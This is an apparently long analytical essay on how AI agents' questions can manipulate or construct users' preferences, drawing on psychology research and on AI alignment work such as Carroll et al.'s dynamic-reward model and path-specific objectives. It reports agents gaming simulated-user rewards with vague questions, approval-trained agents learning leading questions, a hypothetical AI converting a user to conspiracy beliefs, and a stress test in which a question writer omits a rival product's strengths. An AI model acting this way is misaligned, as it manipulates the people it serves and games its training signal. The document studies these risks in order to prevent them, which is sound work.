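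Real users' ratings also seem to favour the wrong responses in some cases. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Claude for signs that it might be disempowering people in ways they would regret. Such conversations were relatively rare, but users gave those with moderate or severe signs a thumbs-up more often than average. A model trained to judge which responses are helpful, honest and harmless also sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher. The study notes that some people may simply want to defer to an assistant, so a high rating doesn't prove that anyone misled them. But training an agent on those ratings would reinforce the behaviour either way.

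Rewards for asking good questions can also be exploited. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent learned to clarify requests by talking to a cooperative simulated user who revealed the task bit by bit. It soon settled on repeating vague questions, such as whether the user had anything else to add, because the simulator revealed the next detail in response to each one. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training. *InfoPO* (2026), which rewards a question for how much the reply changes what the model does next, describes a similar risk. A model could ask broad questions that draw out long replies, which change its next action a lot without supplying the missing fact.

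These agents gained from getting more text out of the user, regardless of its content, so a stricter simulator was a sensible fix. But it wouldn't necessarily help with leading questions. If a simulated user always answers correctly from a hidden instruction, neutral and leading wordings get the same reply. An agent trained with that simulator would gain nothing from asking leading questions, but it also couldn't learn that they mislead real people.

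## When the question changes what the person wants

A question can create the wish it asks about, as with the guest and the plum tart, but the calculations so far assume that the principal has an intent before the agent asks and keeps it afterwards. Someone who hasn't thought about an old project folder for two years may have no wish about it until the agent asks, and then form one in a few seconds based on whatever the question presents.

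### Preferences that people form while answering

Psychologists use the term "constructed preferences" for preferences that people form when asked about them. The idea owes much to Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who asked people about pairs of bets in the early 1970s. Many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. A fixed ranking of the two bets can't produce both answers. Slovic argued that people often work out what they want while answering, and that how they do so depends on the question. People seem to focus more on the chance of winning when they choose between bets, and more on the size of the prize when they price them.

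Baruch Fischhoff, in *Value Elicitation* (1991), described two extreme views. In the first, people have an answer ready for any question about what they value, and an interviewer only has to avoid distorting it. In the second, people have a few basic values and must work out everything else from them when asked, so they need help thinking it through. A principal probably has a mostly ready answer about wedding photos, but mostly has to work one out about five versions of an old slide deck. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from this research that asking about a preference intervenes in how it forms.

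Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked the students whether they would buy each product for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

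The same students were consistent about which products were better. For example, more than 95% of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, such as $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If someone happens to say yes to $25, that answer becomes a precedent, and they will then value a better wine at more than $25. Their later answers are consistent with each other but depend on an arbitrary first answer.

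Lack of information about the products doesn't fully explain this. In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second sound. The researchers then asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50. Although everyone had just heard the sound, the first group wanted about 40 cents on average to listen to more, and the second about 60.

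An agent that checks a principal's replies for consistency could therefore mistake a new preference for an old one. Suppose a principal has no view on deleting some old drafts but says yes because of how the agent worded the question. The agent then asks about old notes and slides, and the principal says yes to both to be consistent. The first question may have produced all three replies, but the agent could take them as evidence of a settled preference for tidiness.

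Researchers disagree about how strong such effects are. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins quotes a study by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, who repeated the procedure with ordinary market goods and found very weak effects. In *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) retested some of the results and argued for caution about first findings in general. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, on the blog Data Colada, that the new data agreed with the original and that Maniadis and colleagues had misread them as a failed replication.

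*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 measurements of how a starting number sways later judgements and found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect was smaller, or absent, when the number was random or when people had a financial incentive. The keyboard experiment used random numbers and a financial incentive, so the gap between $16 and $56 is probably larger than a replication would produce. But an agent's suggestions aren't random, so if it says that most teams delete their drafts after 30 days, the principal may reasonably take this as advice.

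Telling people that they have already expressed a preference can also create one. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose the more attractive of two faces, and the researcher sometimes secretly swaps the photographs before asking for reasons. Many people then give reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2014) found that people noticed at most a third of the swaps. When they saw the same pairs again, they chose the face they had first rejected more often than they would have without the swap.

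In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) similarly changed some of people's answers to a political survey to the opposite view, without telling them. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their attitudes had moved towards the false answers, and had moved further if the researchers had asked them to argue for those answers. The researchers got the same result in a second experiment.

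Agents often summarise what a principal has said before they act on it. If an agent writes "You wanted the drafts gone" when the principal had only complained about clutter, the principal may not notice the difference. Asking "Why don't you need them any more?" could then strengthen the new wish to delete them. Kanwal and Tran note that choices change preferences mainly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. A question is therefore less likely to change what someone wants done with their wedding photos, but agents tend to ask about things people haven't made up their minds about.

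### Helping people find out what they want

An agent that only asks questions may be failing people who don't yet have complete preferences. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that agents should help people form preferences, and that most systems wrongly assume an expert user who can answer any question. Someone buying their first hiking boots can give a size and a budget, but can't say how deep the tread should be if they have never heard that depth affects which ground is safe to walk on.

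Saracay and colleagues borrow three categories of features from the economics of information. People can state a preference about a *search feature*, such as price, when asked. They need to see examples to recognise what they like in an *experience feature*, such as the cut of a neckline. They need an explanation before they can judge a *credence feature*, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell. A feature's category varies from person to person.

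The researchers tested this on 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. Each person answered questions about ten features and could ask for examples or an explanation whenever they were unsure. Nobody could state all ten preferences without help. People stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

These percentages show that the help usually produced an answer, but getting an answer is fairly easy. Some people in Schuman and Presser's surveys gave views on an almost unknown farm bill without any help. Saracay and colleagues counted any preference a participant typed in, and didn't test whether it lasted or whether different examples would have led to a different one.

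The same paper introduces a benchmark called CoShop, with 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a hidden target, the last item a real customer bought or rated highly. The agent can talk to the shopper for up to five turns and then recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by then. The agent and shopper succeed if the pick is the target.

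The highest success rates were 56% for clothes, by GPT-5.2, and 46% for films and 20% for books, both by the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Searching wasn't the main difficulty, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start. When it had to learn those preferences through conversation, it and the shopper succeeded only 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question and 27.7% with shoppers who needed examples and explanations.

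All five models asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. In about a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly. The examples often covered only features the shopper already knew about. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's item descriptions with complete ones, the share of preferences that shoppers had formed by the end rose from 44% to 61%, and the success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Newer models may do better.

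An explanation that helps someone form a preference can also determine what they prefer. Suppose an agent explains that lyocell is soft and that its makers recycle most of the solvent, but mentions viscose only as the cheaper alternative. A shopper who had no view before now wants lyocell. The explanation can have this effect even if every statement in it is true and the shopper is grateful for it.

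CoShop can't detect this kind of steering, because each simulated shopper's hidden target determines in advance what they will want. If the target is made of viscose, any explanation of the two fabrics will make the shopper want viscose, even if it praises lyocell. Shoppers also never revise their preferences, which Saracay and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents help people discover preferences they already have, although they argue that real people often don't have preferences in advance.

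Leaving something out also influences the person. If the agent doesn't mention the width of the boots, the hiker may buy a pair that pinches. An agent has to decide which features to mention, in what order and with which examples. Kanwal and Tran reasonably describe such influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself, but how to score it is a harder problem.

### Scoring a question that changes minds

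In the previous section, 60% of the principals who wanted the files kept said yes to the leading question "This folder is only taking up space, so I'll delete it, all right?" They still wanted their files, so their answers were false. Now suppose the question instead changes their minds, and they come to want the folder gone as much as the principals who wanted that from the start.

The agent still hears yes 91.2% of the time, and deletes the files. Judged by what people want afterwards, each of these deletions is worth 10 points:

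$$0.8 \times 0.99 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0.60 \times 10 = 7.92 + 1.20 = 9.12$$

The people whose preferences the question changed lose 90 points each if the outcome is scored by what they wanted before. The average is then −2.88, the same as when their yes answers were false.

A neutral question that gets a perfectly accurate answer and changes nobody's mind scores 8 by either standard.

| Question | Score by later wishes | Score by earlier wishes |
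|---|---|---|
| Leading, and changes minds | 9.12 | −2.88 |
| Neutral and perfectly accurate | 8 | 8 |

So an agent that serves the principal's later wishes gains 1.12 points by changing the principal's mind, even compared with getting a perfect answer to an honest question, while an agent that serves the earlier wishes loses 10.88. The agents differ only in which wishes they count, since neither misreads the principal or earns points for approvals themselves.

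The case for changing minds is fragile, though. If the agent gave people's earlier wishes a tenth of the weight, the leading question would score 7.92, less than the neutral one. The agent also has to be nearly certain that the conversions are real. If a fraction $g$ of the extra yeses come from people who have changed their minds, and the rest are false, the leading question scores $-2.88 + 12g$ when judged by later wishes. That exceeds 8 only if $g$ is above about 91%. The agent can't learn $g$ from the replies, because a principal who has changed their mind and one who just wants to end the conversation both say yes.

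The gain also depends on the example giving 10 points for deleting files that someone wants deleted, but 0 for keeping files that someone wants kept. Suppose we add 10 points to both outcomes for people who want their files, so that archiving is worth 10 to them and deletion −80. With fixed intents, this changes none of the agent's decisions, because deletion is still 90 points worse than archiving for those people. But when the question can change what people want, the neutral question now scores 10 and the leading one 9.92, even if we judge the outcomes by what people want after being asked.

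The motive to change people's wishes therefore came from treating one satisfied wish as better than another. People's choices between deleting and archiving can't show whether that is right, because they show only how people rank the options given the wishes they already have.

Some principals had no wish before the question, so they can't be scored by their earlier wishes. If everyone the leading question moved had been undecided, nobody could say whether it had lost them 90 points.

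### Which preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) builds a formal model of this problem. In its opening example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can't respect both her earlier and her current wishes.

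Their model extends the Markov decision process, which is like the POMDP that robotics researchers used, except that the agent can see the state. A single reward function normally scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, $R_\theta$. So far, $\theta$ has stood for a fixed intent. Here it stands for the person's whole state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and it can change along with the world:

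$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability that the world moves to state $s_{t+1}$ and the person's mind to $\theta_{t+1}$, given where both are at time $t$ and the AI's action $a_t$. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP.

The same event can now score differently depending on the principal's state of mind. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The folder case is normatively ambiguous once a question can change the principal's mind, because deletion is best under one state of mind and archiving is best under the other.

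A developer choosing a policy must decide which of the principal's states of mind to use when scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for this. The table applies them to the folder case, assuming that principals would not have changed their minds on their own, that the agent could lead any principal to want either outcome, and that archiving counts as doing nothing.

| Standard | Preferences that score the outcome | What the agent does |
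|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Asks the leading question |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Asks the leading question |
| Initial | Those the person started with | Asks the neutral question |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Asks the neutral question |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Asks the neutral question |
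| Myopic | Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Archives without asking, because a question pays off only later |
| Privileged | A set that the developer picks as correct | Depends on the developer |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Archives without asking |

The real-time and final standards reward the agent for making people easier to satisfy. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 under his original preferences but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100 under his new preferences. The real-time standard favours converting Bob if the AI plans at least three steps ahead. The final standard favours it even if the AI plans only one step ahead, because his original preferences no longer count.

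Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the AI can permanently switch a person from one reward function to another. If the person's average score can be higher after the switch than it could ever be without it, the real-time standard will favour the switch as long as the AI plans far enough ahead. This is because the gain keeps adding up and eventually outweighs the one-time loss from changing the person's mind.

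Making the AI short-sighted can remove that incentive, but it leaves others. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will show clickbait, because people click on it now and lose trust in the recommendations later. A recommender with a longer horizon would detect that loss. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people.

The initial, natural-shifts and constrained standards choose the neutral question here, but they would also stop the agent from helping someone think. Suppose a principal wants the folder deleted because they have forgotten that it contains signed contracts. If the agent mentions the contracts, the principal will want the files kept. The initial standard still values deletion at 10 points and archiving at 0, so the agent loses 10 points by mentioning them. The natural-shifts standard gives the same result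 if the principal would never have remembered unaided. The constrained standard forbids the agent to mention the contracts, because that would change what the principal wants.

An agent can also have a reason to change someone's preferences while serving the ones they started with. Another of the paper's characters, Derek, longs to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, but he then hates the life, and each further step as a poet is worth −10 to him. Judged by his initial preferences, the assistant should keep encouraging him.

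The developer could instead decide directly which preferences are right, which is the privileged standard. This works if the developer chooses correctly, but it leaves the developer to solve the whole problem.

The researchers' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. From the policies that pass, the agent must choose one that can't be swapped for another that scores higher under some of those reward functions and lower under none. Under this standard, the agent could never delete the folder, even for a principal who has always wanted it gone, because some question might have made that principal want the files.

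Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for being so cautious, and slightly overstate the problem by saying that inaction always satisfies it. Inaction always passes the first condition, but it fails the second if the agent could do something that helps according to one reward function and harms according to none, such as labelling the folder clearly. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will often be the only option left. They suggest that if an AI can do nothing unambiguously good in some setting, developers should ask whether to build it.

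Several common training methods resemble these standards. Recommenders that learn from clicks come close to the real-time standard, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the final standard, because people rate a response after reading it, when it has already affected them. A reward model that developers train once and then keep using resembles the initial standard. These matches are loose, but they suggest that developers choose a standard even when they don't mean to.

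Carroll and colleagues also assumed that the AI knows every reward function and how each one changes. Real agents know neither, which makes their task harder. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which wishes count when a person's wishes change.

### Separating legitimate changes from illegitimate ones

Most people would say that Bob's AI wronged him, but that an agent does its principal a favour by reminding them about the contracts. The mathematics doesn't show why, because Bob's scores would also fit someone who hates the first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome.

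In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. The risk of preventing legitimate changes matters for assistants that remember their users. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system strongly tied to someone's past preferences will serve them less and less well as they and their society change.

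One way to draw the line is to ask whether the person approves of the change afterwards. Kanwal and Tran include a version of this, which they call reflective endorsement. If $\tau$ is everything that happened and $\theta_T$ is the person's state of mind at the end, they require

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) < \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied the person is, looking back, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction that the developer will tolerate. This catches changes that people regret. But Bob, now a conspiracy theorist, doesn't regret anything, and the converted principals are glad that their files are gone. The test has the same weakness as the final standard.

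Kanwal and Tran respond that endorsement is only one of several conditions. They also want changes in preferences to be coherent and grounded in evidence, with limits on manipulation. Bob's new beliefs would presumably fail the evidence condition. That condition helps with conspiracy theories but less with the folder, because the converted principals need not believe anything false.

Their coherence condition compares layers of what someone wants, from momentary urges through practical goals to identity and lasting values. It adds up the conflict between the layers over time and limits the total. Under this condition, an agent shouldn't talk a principal who values careful record-keeping into deleting records to tidy a disk.

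However, an agent could also satisfy the condition in a worse way, by persuading the principal to stop caring about records. Coherence alone doesn't show that a preference is the person's own, and the students in the keyboard experiment were coherent too. In Kanwal and Tran's own example, someone who works long hours to support their family should revise those hours if they start to harm the family. This suggests allowing changes that bring a practical goal into line with a deeper commitment, but not changes that remove the commitment. The distinction works as long as people's deeper commitments are more settled than their views about folders, which seems likely but isn't guaranteed.

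Another approach is to judge the change by how it came about, regardless of the result. Someone who decides to learn about jazz, goes to concerts and could stop at any time has directed the change themselves, unlike someone who comes to love jazz because a cult wore them down. The difficulty is that a leading question doesn't coerce the principal, who could have said no, just as people can close a recommender's next video.

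Defenders of this approach can reply that control comes in degrees, and depends not only on whether the person is free to refuse but also on whether they notice the influence and can reverse the change later. The analysts in Anthropic's trial seldom credited the agent, so most were probably in a poor position to resist its influence. A principal who has second thoughts after the agent has destroyed the files can't get them back. By this test, the same leading question is less objectionable if the agent only moves the files to a recycle bin.

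A fourth test is whether the person changed their mind by considering relevant information. This explains why the reminder about the contracts seems legitimate, since it gives the principal a fact that bears on the decision. The test can be hard to apply. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines how people's moral judgements shift over time, and two of its participants gradually changed how they made decisions. If they had stopped considering all the information, an AI should perhaps ignore the change, but if they had been working out what they thought, their later decisions would be the better guide.

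The AI should give recent answers more weight if the person's view has developed, but treat the variation as noise if their attention has lapsed. An agent that can talk to the person can also show them the neglected information again and check whether they still hold the new preference.

An agent can steer a principal even with true statements. "This folder is only taking up space" might be accurate, and so might every sentence in praise of lyocell, so the test has to cover what the agent leaves out as well as what it says. If a principal still wants the folder gone after hearing the best reason to keep it, there is more reason to treat that preference as their own than if they had heard only about disk space. An agent can't present every consideration, so somebody has to judge which ones are relevant, but that is a narrower judgement than deciding what the principal ought to want.

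The last approach is to ask people in advance how they are willing to be influenced. Alice did this when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests. Carroll and colleagues say that their model can represent such wishes only indirectly, and suggest extending it so that a reward function can score a change from one set of preferences to another. A person could then object in advance to becoming a conspiracy theorist, or welcome becoming a jazz lover.

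Enforcing advance wishes can prevent legitimate changes, such as when Alice's health improves or she decides that her old rule was too strict. People also can't foresee everything they will come to care about. These problems are smaller for wishes about methods than for wishes about outcomes. "Don't let me order fast food" may go out of date, but "don't try to talk me into things" leaves Alice free to change her mind for her own reasons. A principal who has never thought about the old folder can't say in advance what should happen to it, but can still ask the agent not to argue for deleting it.

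## Writing and auditing questions so that they do not steer

Few principals will think to ask an agent not to argue for deleting the old folder, so most of the protection has to come from the people who build and check the agent. A designer can reduce steering at every stage of a question, from choosing its subject to showing it on the screen. An auditor then has to test the finished agent on people, because several of these measures can fail without the designer noticing.

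### Choosing what to ask

The agent should ask the question with the highest value of information for the principal's decision, regardless of which reply it favors. This rules out a question such as "Do you need the disk space more than the old drafts?" if everyone would say yes to it. A designer can enforce the rule by having the agent write down, before it asks, what it will do after each possible reply. If it would do the same thing in every case, it shouldn't ask.

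The rule takes some computation and depends on a response model that includes the effect of wording. An agent that takes every reply as true expects a leading question to be as useful as a neutral one, so it has no reason under the rule to avoid leading questions. The rule also fails when the agent is nearly certain what the principal wants and needs only permission, because a question that gets more yeses then has a higher value. Designers should therefore also ban leading wordings outright.

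The program that writes the questions also shouldn't be told whose interest a reply serves. In Li's stress test with the shopping assistant, only the question writer was told which product had a sponsor. That information alone changed no recommendations, but it let the writer follow an instruction to leave out the rival product's greatest strength, and that omission did change them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* uses a better prompt for its kitchen tasks. The prompt gives the question writer the task, the kitchen layout, the preferences the user might have and the earlier questions and answers, and instructs it to write the one question that would best reveal the user's preferences. Nothing in the prompt indicates that anyone hopes for a particular reply.

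Hiding a shop's interest from the question writer takes a designer little effort, but the shop may have honest reasons to ask about what it sells, and a writer without that information will sometimes ask about products the shop doesn't stock. The measure fails if the writer can guess the interest from context, for instance because the shop's own brand is on the list. It also fails if the writer has already learned to ask leading questions from training on approvals.

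### Wording the options

A fair question states what the principal would gain and lose with each option. For the folder, the agent could write: "Deleting frees 40 gigabytes, but nobody can recover the 300 files. Archiving keeps them, but they will take longer to find. Which would you prefer?" This prevents the agent from mentioning only one option's gains and only the other's losses. The principal has more to read, and the agent must know enough to describe both options.

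Assistants are more likely to leave out the second half of the trade-off when people want short answers. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants on 20 scenarios where the user had a choice to make, and measured how often they told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. This happened in at most 3% of answers when the stored notes about the user were neutral, in 3% to 38% when the notes included a preference for short answers, and in 15% to 55% when the user asked the assistant to keep it simple. Designers should therefore include the trade-off in even the shortest question.

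Even a well-written question may not reach the principal intact. *Structured Input Showdown*, a developer's comparison of coding tools, found that Claude Code shortened long option descriptions to fit its interface, and that Codex often reduced them to keywords. Designers can write descriptions short enough to appear in full, or stop the model from rewriting them.

Balanced wording also doesn't keep people alert to bad recommendations afterwards. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, every option in the assistant's questions came with a benefit and a downside, yet people who answered the questions accepted more faulty recommendations.

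An agent can also steer users by leaving options unmentioned. *Morae* (2025), a system that pauses an agent when the user has a choice to make, instructs the agent to gather any missing details before it pauses. If a form contains default values, the agent must point them out and explain what accepting them would mean. Otherwise, an agent could ask a fair question about the colour of a phone but leave a pre-ticked insurance policy in the basket without mentioning it.

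Every question should also let the principal reply "no preference" or "explain more". Schuman and Presser's question about the farm bill showed that such an option stops many people from inventing a view. In the folder example, suppose 20% of principals would otherwise give a wrong answer. If they choose "no preference", the value of the question rises from 2.8 to 6.4 points, because the agent archives the folder when it has learned nothing.

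The drawback is that some people with a mild preference will choose "no preference" to save effort. The agent can also read too much into that answer. Saracay and colleagues describe a conversation in which GPT-5.2 asked one round of questions, heard that the shopper was "open" or "flexible" about most of the other features, and stopped asking. Shoppers may be flexible about a neckline only because they haven't seen any examples. If the choice matters, the agent should show some examples before it takes "no preference" as final.

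"Explain more" is for people who can't answer yet. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarification in software engineering, points out that anyone can answer "Can you provide more details?", but the reply gives the agent little guidance. A question about the internal state of a cache manager, a program that stores data temporarily, might be useful, but most users don't know the answer. An explanation can make some of these questions answerable, but it takes time and may itself steer the principal, as in the example of the two fabrics.

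### Order and recommendations

Randomising the order of options spreads the advantage of being near the top of the list evenly across them. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) randomised the options' positions on the screen in a study of how to prioritise COVID-19 patients. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) did the same for language models that choose on a user's behalf. It kept the option labels fixed, so it didn't balance any effect of the label format.

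Randomising the order of options evens out the bias towards the first one over many users, but each principal still sees one option first. It also prevents designers from using a helpful order, such as cheapest to most expensive. A fixed order can be better when one mistake is much worse than the other. For example, if 20% of principals take whichever option comes first and the rest answer correctly, putting the safer option first means that any mistakes are of the less harmful kind.

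| Order of options | Value of the answer |
|---|---|
| "Delete" always first | 4.4 |
| Random | 5.4 |
| "Archive" always first | 6.4 |

Putting "archive" first still steers people, but those who choose wrongly because of it lose 10 points each instead of 90. Random order makes more sense when no answer is obviously safer, such as when choosing between two page layouts.

Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), of Bocconi University, Stanford and Reddit, give a different argument for varying the order of questions in *Controlling the Conversation*. They study how well a platform achieves its own aims, not how to protect the user. In their model, an assistant earns different amounts from different items and doesn't know the user's tastes. Each question splits the remaining items into groups, and the user picks the group with the highest average value to them. This repeats until one item is left.

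Suppose the items are three restaurants, and the platform earns 10 if the user picks A or B but 1 if they pick C. Every user values C at 1. Half of them value A at 0.5 and B at 0, and the other half the reverse. If the assistant first proposes the restaurant that the user values at 0.5, the user accepts, because the other two also average 0.5 and the model breaks ties in the platform's favour. If it first proposes the one the user values at 0, the user declines and ends up at C.

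A platform that always proposes A earns 1 from each user who prefers B to A. If it chooses between A and B at random, it earns 5.5 on average from either kind of user, or 55% of what it could earn if it knew their tastes. Banchio and colleagues prove that, with $n$ items, the best random policy always earns more than $1/(n-1)$ of that amount, while a fixed policy may earn almost none of it. But users get the same 0.75 on average whether the platform always proposes A or chooses at random.

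In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares a predictable assistant to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. Some customers will follow the advice and others will ignore it. Varying the order makes the waiter more effective, so this result is not evidence that random order protects customers.

If the agent has a recommendation, it should usually withhold it until the principal has replied once, so that the first reply reflects the principal's wishes without the agent's advice. This takes an extra turn, and a principal who knows little about the subject may find the first question hard to answer. The benefit is also lost if the agent replaces the first reply with a later one, because people often switch when an agent disagrees with them, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. The agent should keep both replies and treat a switch as acceptance of its advice,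 not as better evidence of what the principal wanted.

A designer who labels a recommended option from the start should be able to explain why the advice justifies its influence on the answer. That is easy when the question is which database to use, but hard when it is whether someone wants their own files. Telling people where a recommendation comes from may do little to reduce its influence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose e-books. People chose sponsored books far more often when a chatbot tried to persuade them than when the books were placed in search results, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect.

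### Changing what the agent gains

Rules about wording can't anticipate every way of steering, so some researchers have tried to remove the agent's reason to do it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a penalty for moving people's preferences away from a path that the designers trust. One such path is how preferences would develop if the system recommended items at random, which approximates having no recommender at all. A model trained on past use predicts how a new recommender would change its users, so designers can check it before release. They measure the distance from the trusted path as

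$$D = \sum_t E\left[x_t^{\top}u_t - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

$x_t$ describes the item the user chooses at time $t$, $u_t$ represents their preferences under the new recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ represents the preferences they would have had on the trusted path. Each product is the item's value under one of these sets of preferences, so $D$ is large when people choose things they like now but would not otherwise have liked.

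In the folder example, the trusted path is what principals want after the neutral question. The leading question that changes minds converts 12% of all principals to wanting deletion. Deletion is worth 10 points to them after that question and would have been worth −90 after the neutral one, so $D$ is $0.12 \times 100 = 12$. The leading question beat the neutral one by 1.12 points when scored by what principals want afterwards, so subtracting a tenth of $D$, or 1.2 points, is enough to reverse the order.

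In a simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on the researchers' measure than one that looked only one step ahead, which in turn scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. However, the penalty also applies to harmless changes. If a principal agrees to deletion because the agent has truthfully told them about a full backup, $D$ rises by as much as if they had given in to a leading question.

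A different baseline might allow such changes. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes that an AI system should influence someone's views the way a deliberative poll would. In these polls, randomly chosen citizens with differing views discuss policy questions, and organisers measure their opinions before and after. Designers could use this as a standard for political topics, but there are no deliberative polls on everyday questions such as what to do with an old project folder.

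Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the path through the person from the agent's objective. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to score and easy to manipulate, as someone's political beliefs are. Their agent judges an action $a$ by

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part would have turned out if the agent had taken a default action $\bar a$. An agent that scores actions this way gains nothing by changing the delicate part.

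In one example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent scores the short route as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route.

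In the folder example, the delicate part is what the principal wants, and the default action is to ask the neutral question. The agent therefore calculates as though people who want their files will still want them and say no. A leading question that works only by changing what people want scores 7.92, and the neutral question scores 8, so the agent has no reason to prefer the leading one.

The designer has to choose carefully what counts as delicate. If both the principal's wishes and their reply counted, and the default were to ask nothing, no question would have any value, because a question helps only through its reply. If only the wishes count, an agent rewarded for approvals can still gain from a false yes.

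Path-specific objectives also don't prevent accidental influence, only deliberate influence. Farquhar and colleagues contrast them with making users type "Delete my_repo" before they delete a repository, which prevents accidents but won't stop someone determined to delete it. In a simulated article recommender, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Preferences still drifted, even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Designers also need a simulation or strong assumptions to calculate the objective, since experiments can't in general reveal such effects over more than one step.

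The remaining proposal is to make the learning process uninfluenceable, so that the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control. Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any process. The designer fixes a default policy $\pi$ and defines the goal in each possible world $\mu$ by what the agent would have learned there if it had followed that policy:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

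In one test with the banker and the doctor, the two parents answered independently and the father was closer. An ordinary agent asked the father because he was fewer steps away, and by its own calculation it averaged 5.2. Judged by the mother's answer, which counted as correct, it averaged only 2.45. An agent whose default policy was to ask the mother walked further and scored 5.0. Similarly, an agent whose goal is "what the principal would say to the neutral question" can't replace the principal with a colleague who replies faster. The designer has to fix that question in advance, and an honest mistake in the principal's answer would still become part of the goal.

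### Measuring how far a wording moves people

To measure how much a question's wording steers real people, an auditor can write two versions that push toward opposite answers and randomly assign each person to see one. One version might be "This folder is only taking up space. Shall I delete it?" and the other "You may need this folder one day. Shall I keep it?" Because assignment is random, about the same share of each group should want the folder deleted, so any difference beyond chance in how often they choose deletion comes from the wording.

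Suppose 500 people see each version, and 82% of the first group and 72% of the second choose deletion. The gap is 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 15). If some people choose whichever answer the wording favors and everyone else answers correctly, the gap equals the share who follow the wording. The table applies this 10% share to 1,000 principals, of whom 800 want the files deleted and 200 want them kept.

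| The wording favours | People it moves | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 20 who wanted their files | 1,800 |
| Keeping | 80 who wanted them gone | 800 |

Switching from one wording to the other changes 100 answers in 1,000. This gap is realistic, since Krosnick's review found about the same for people's tendency to agree with statements. The auditor should also show a third group the agent's actual question, to see where it falls between the two extremes.

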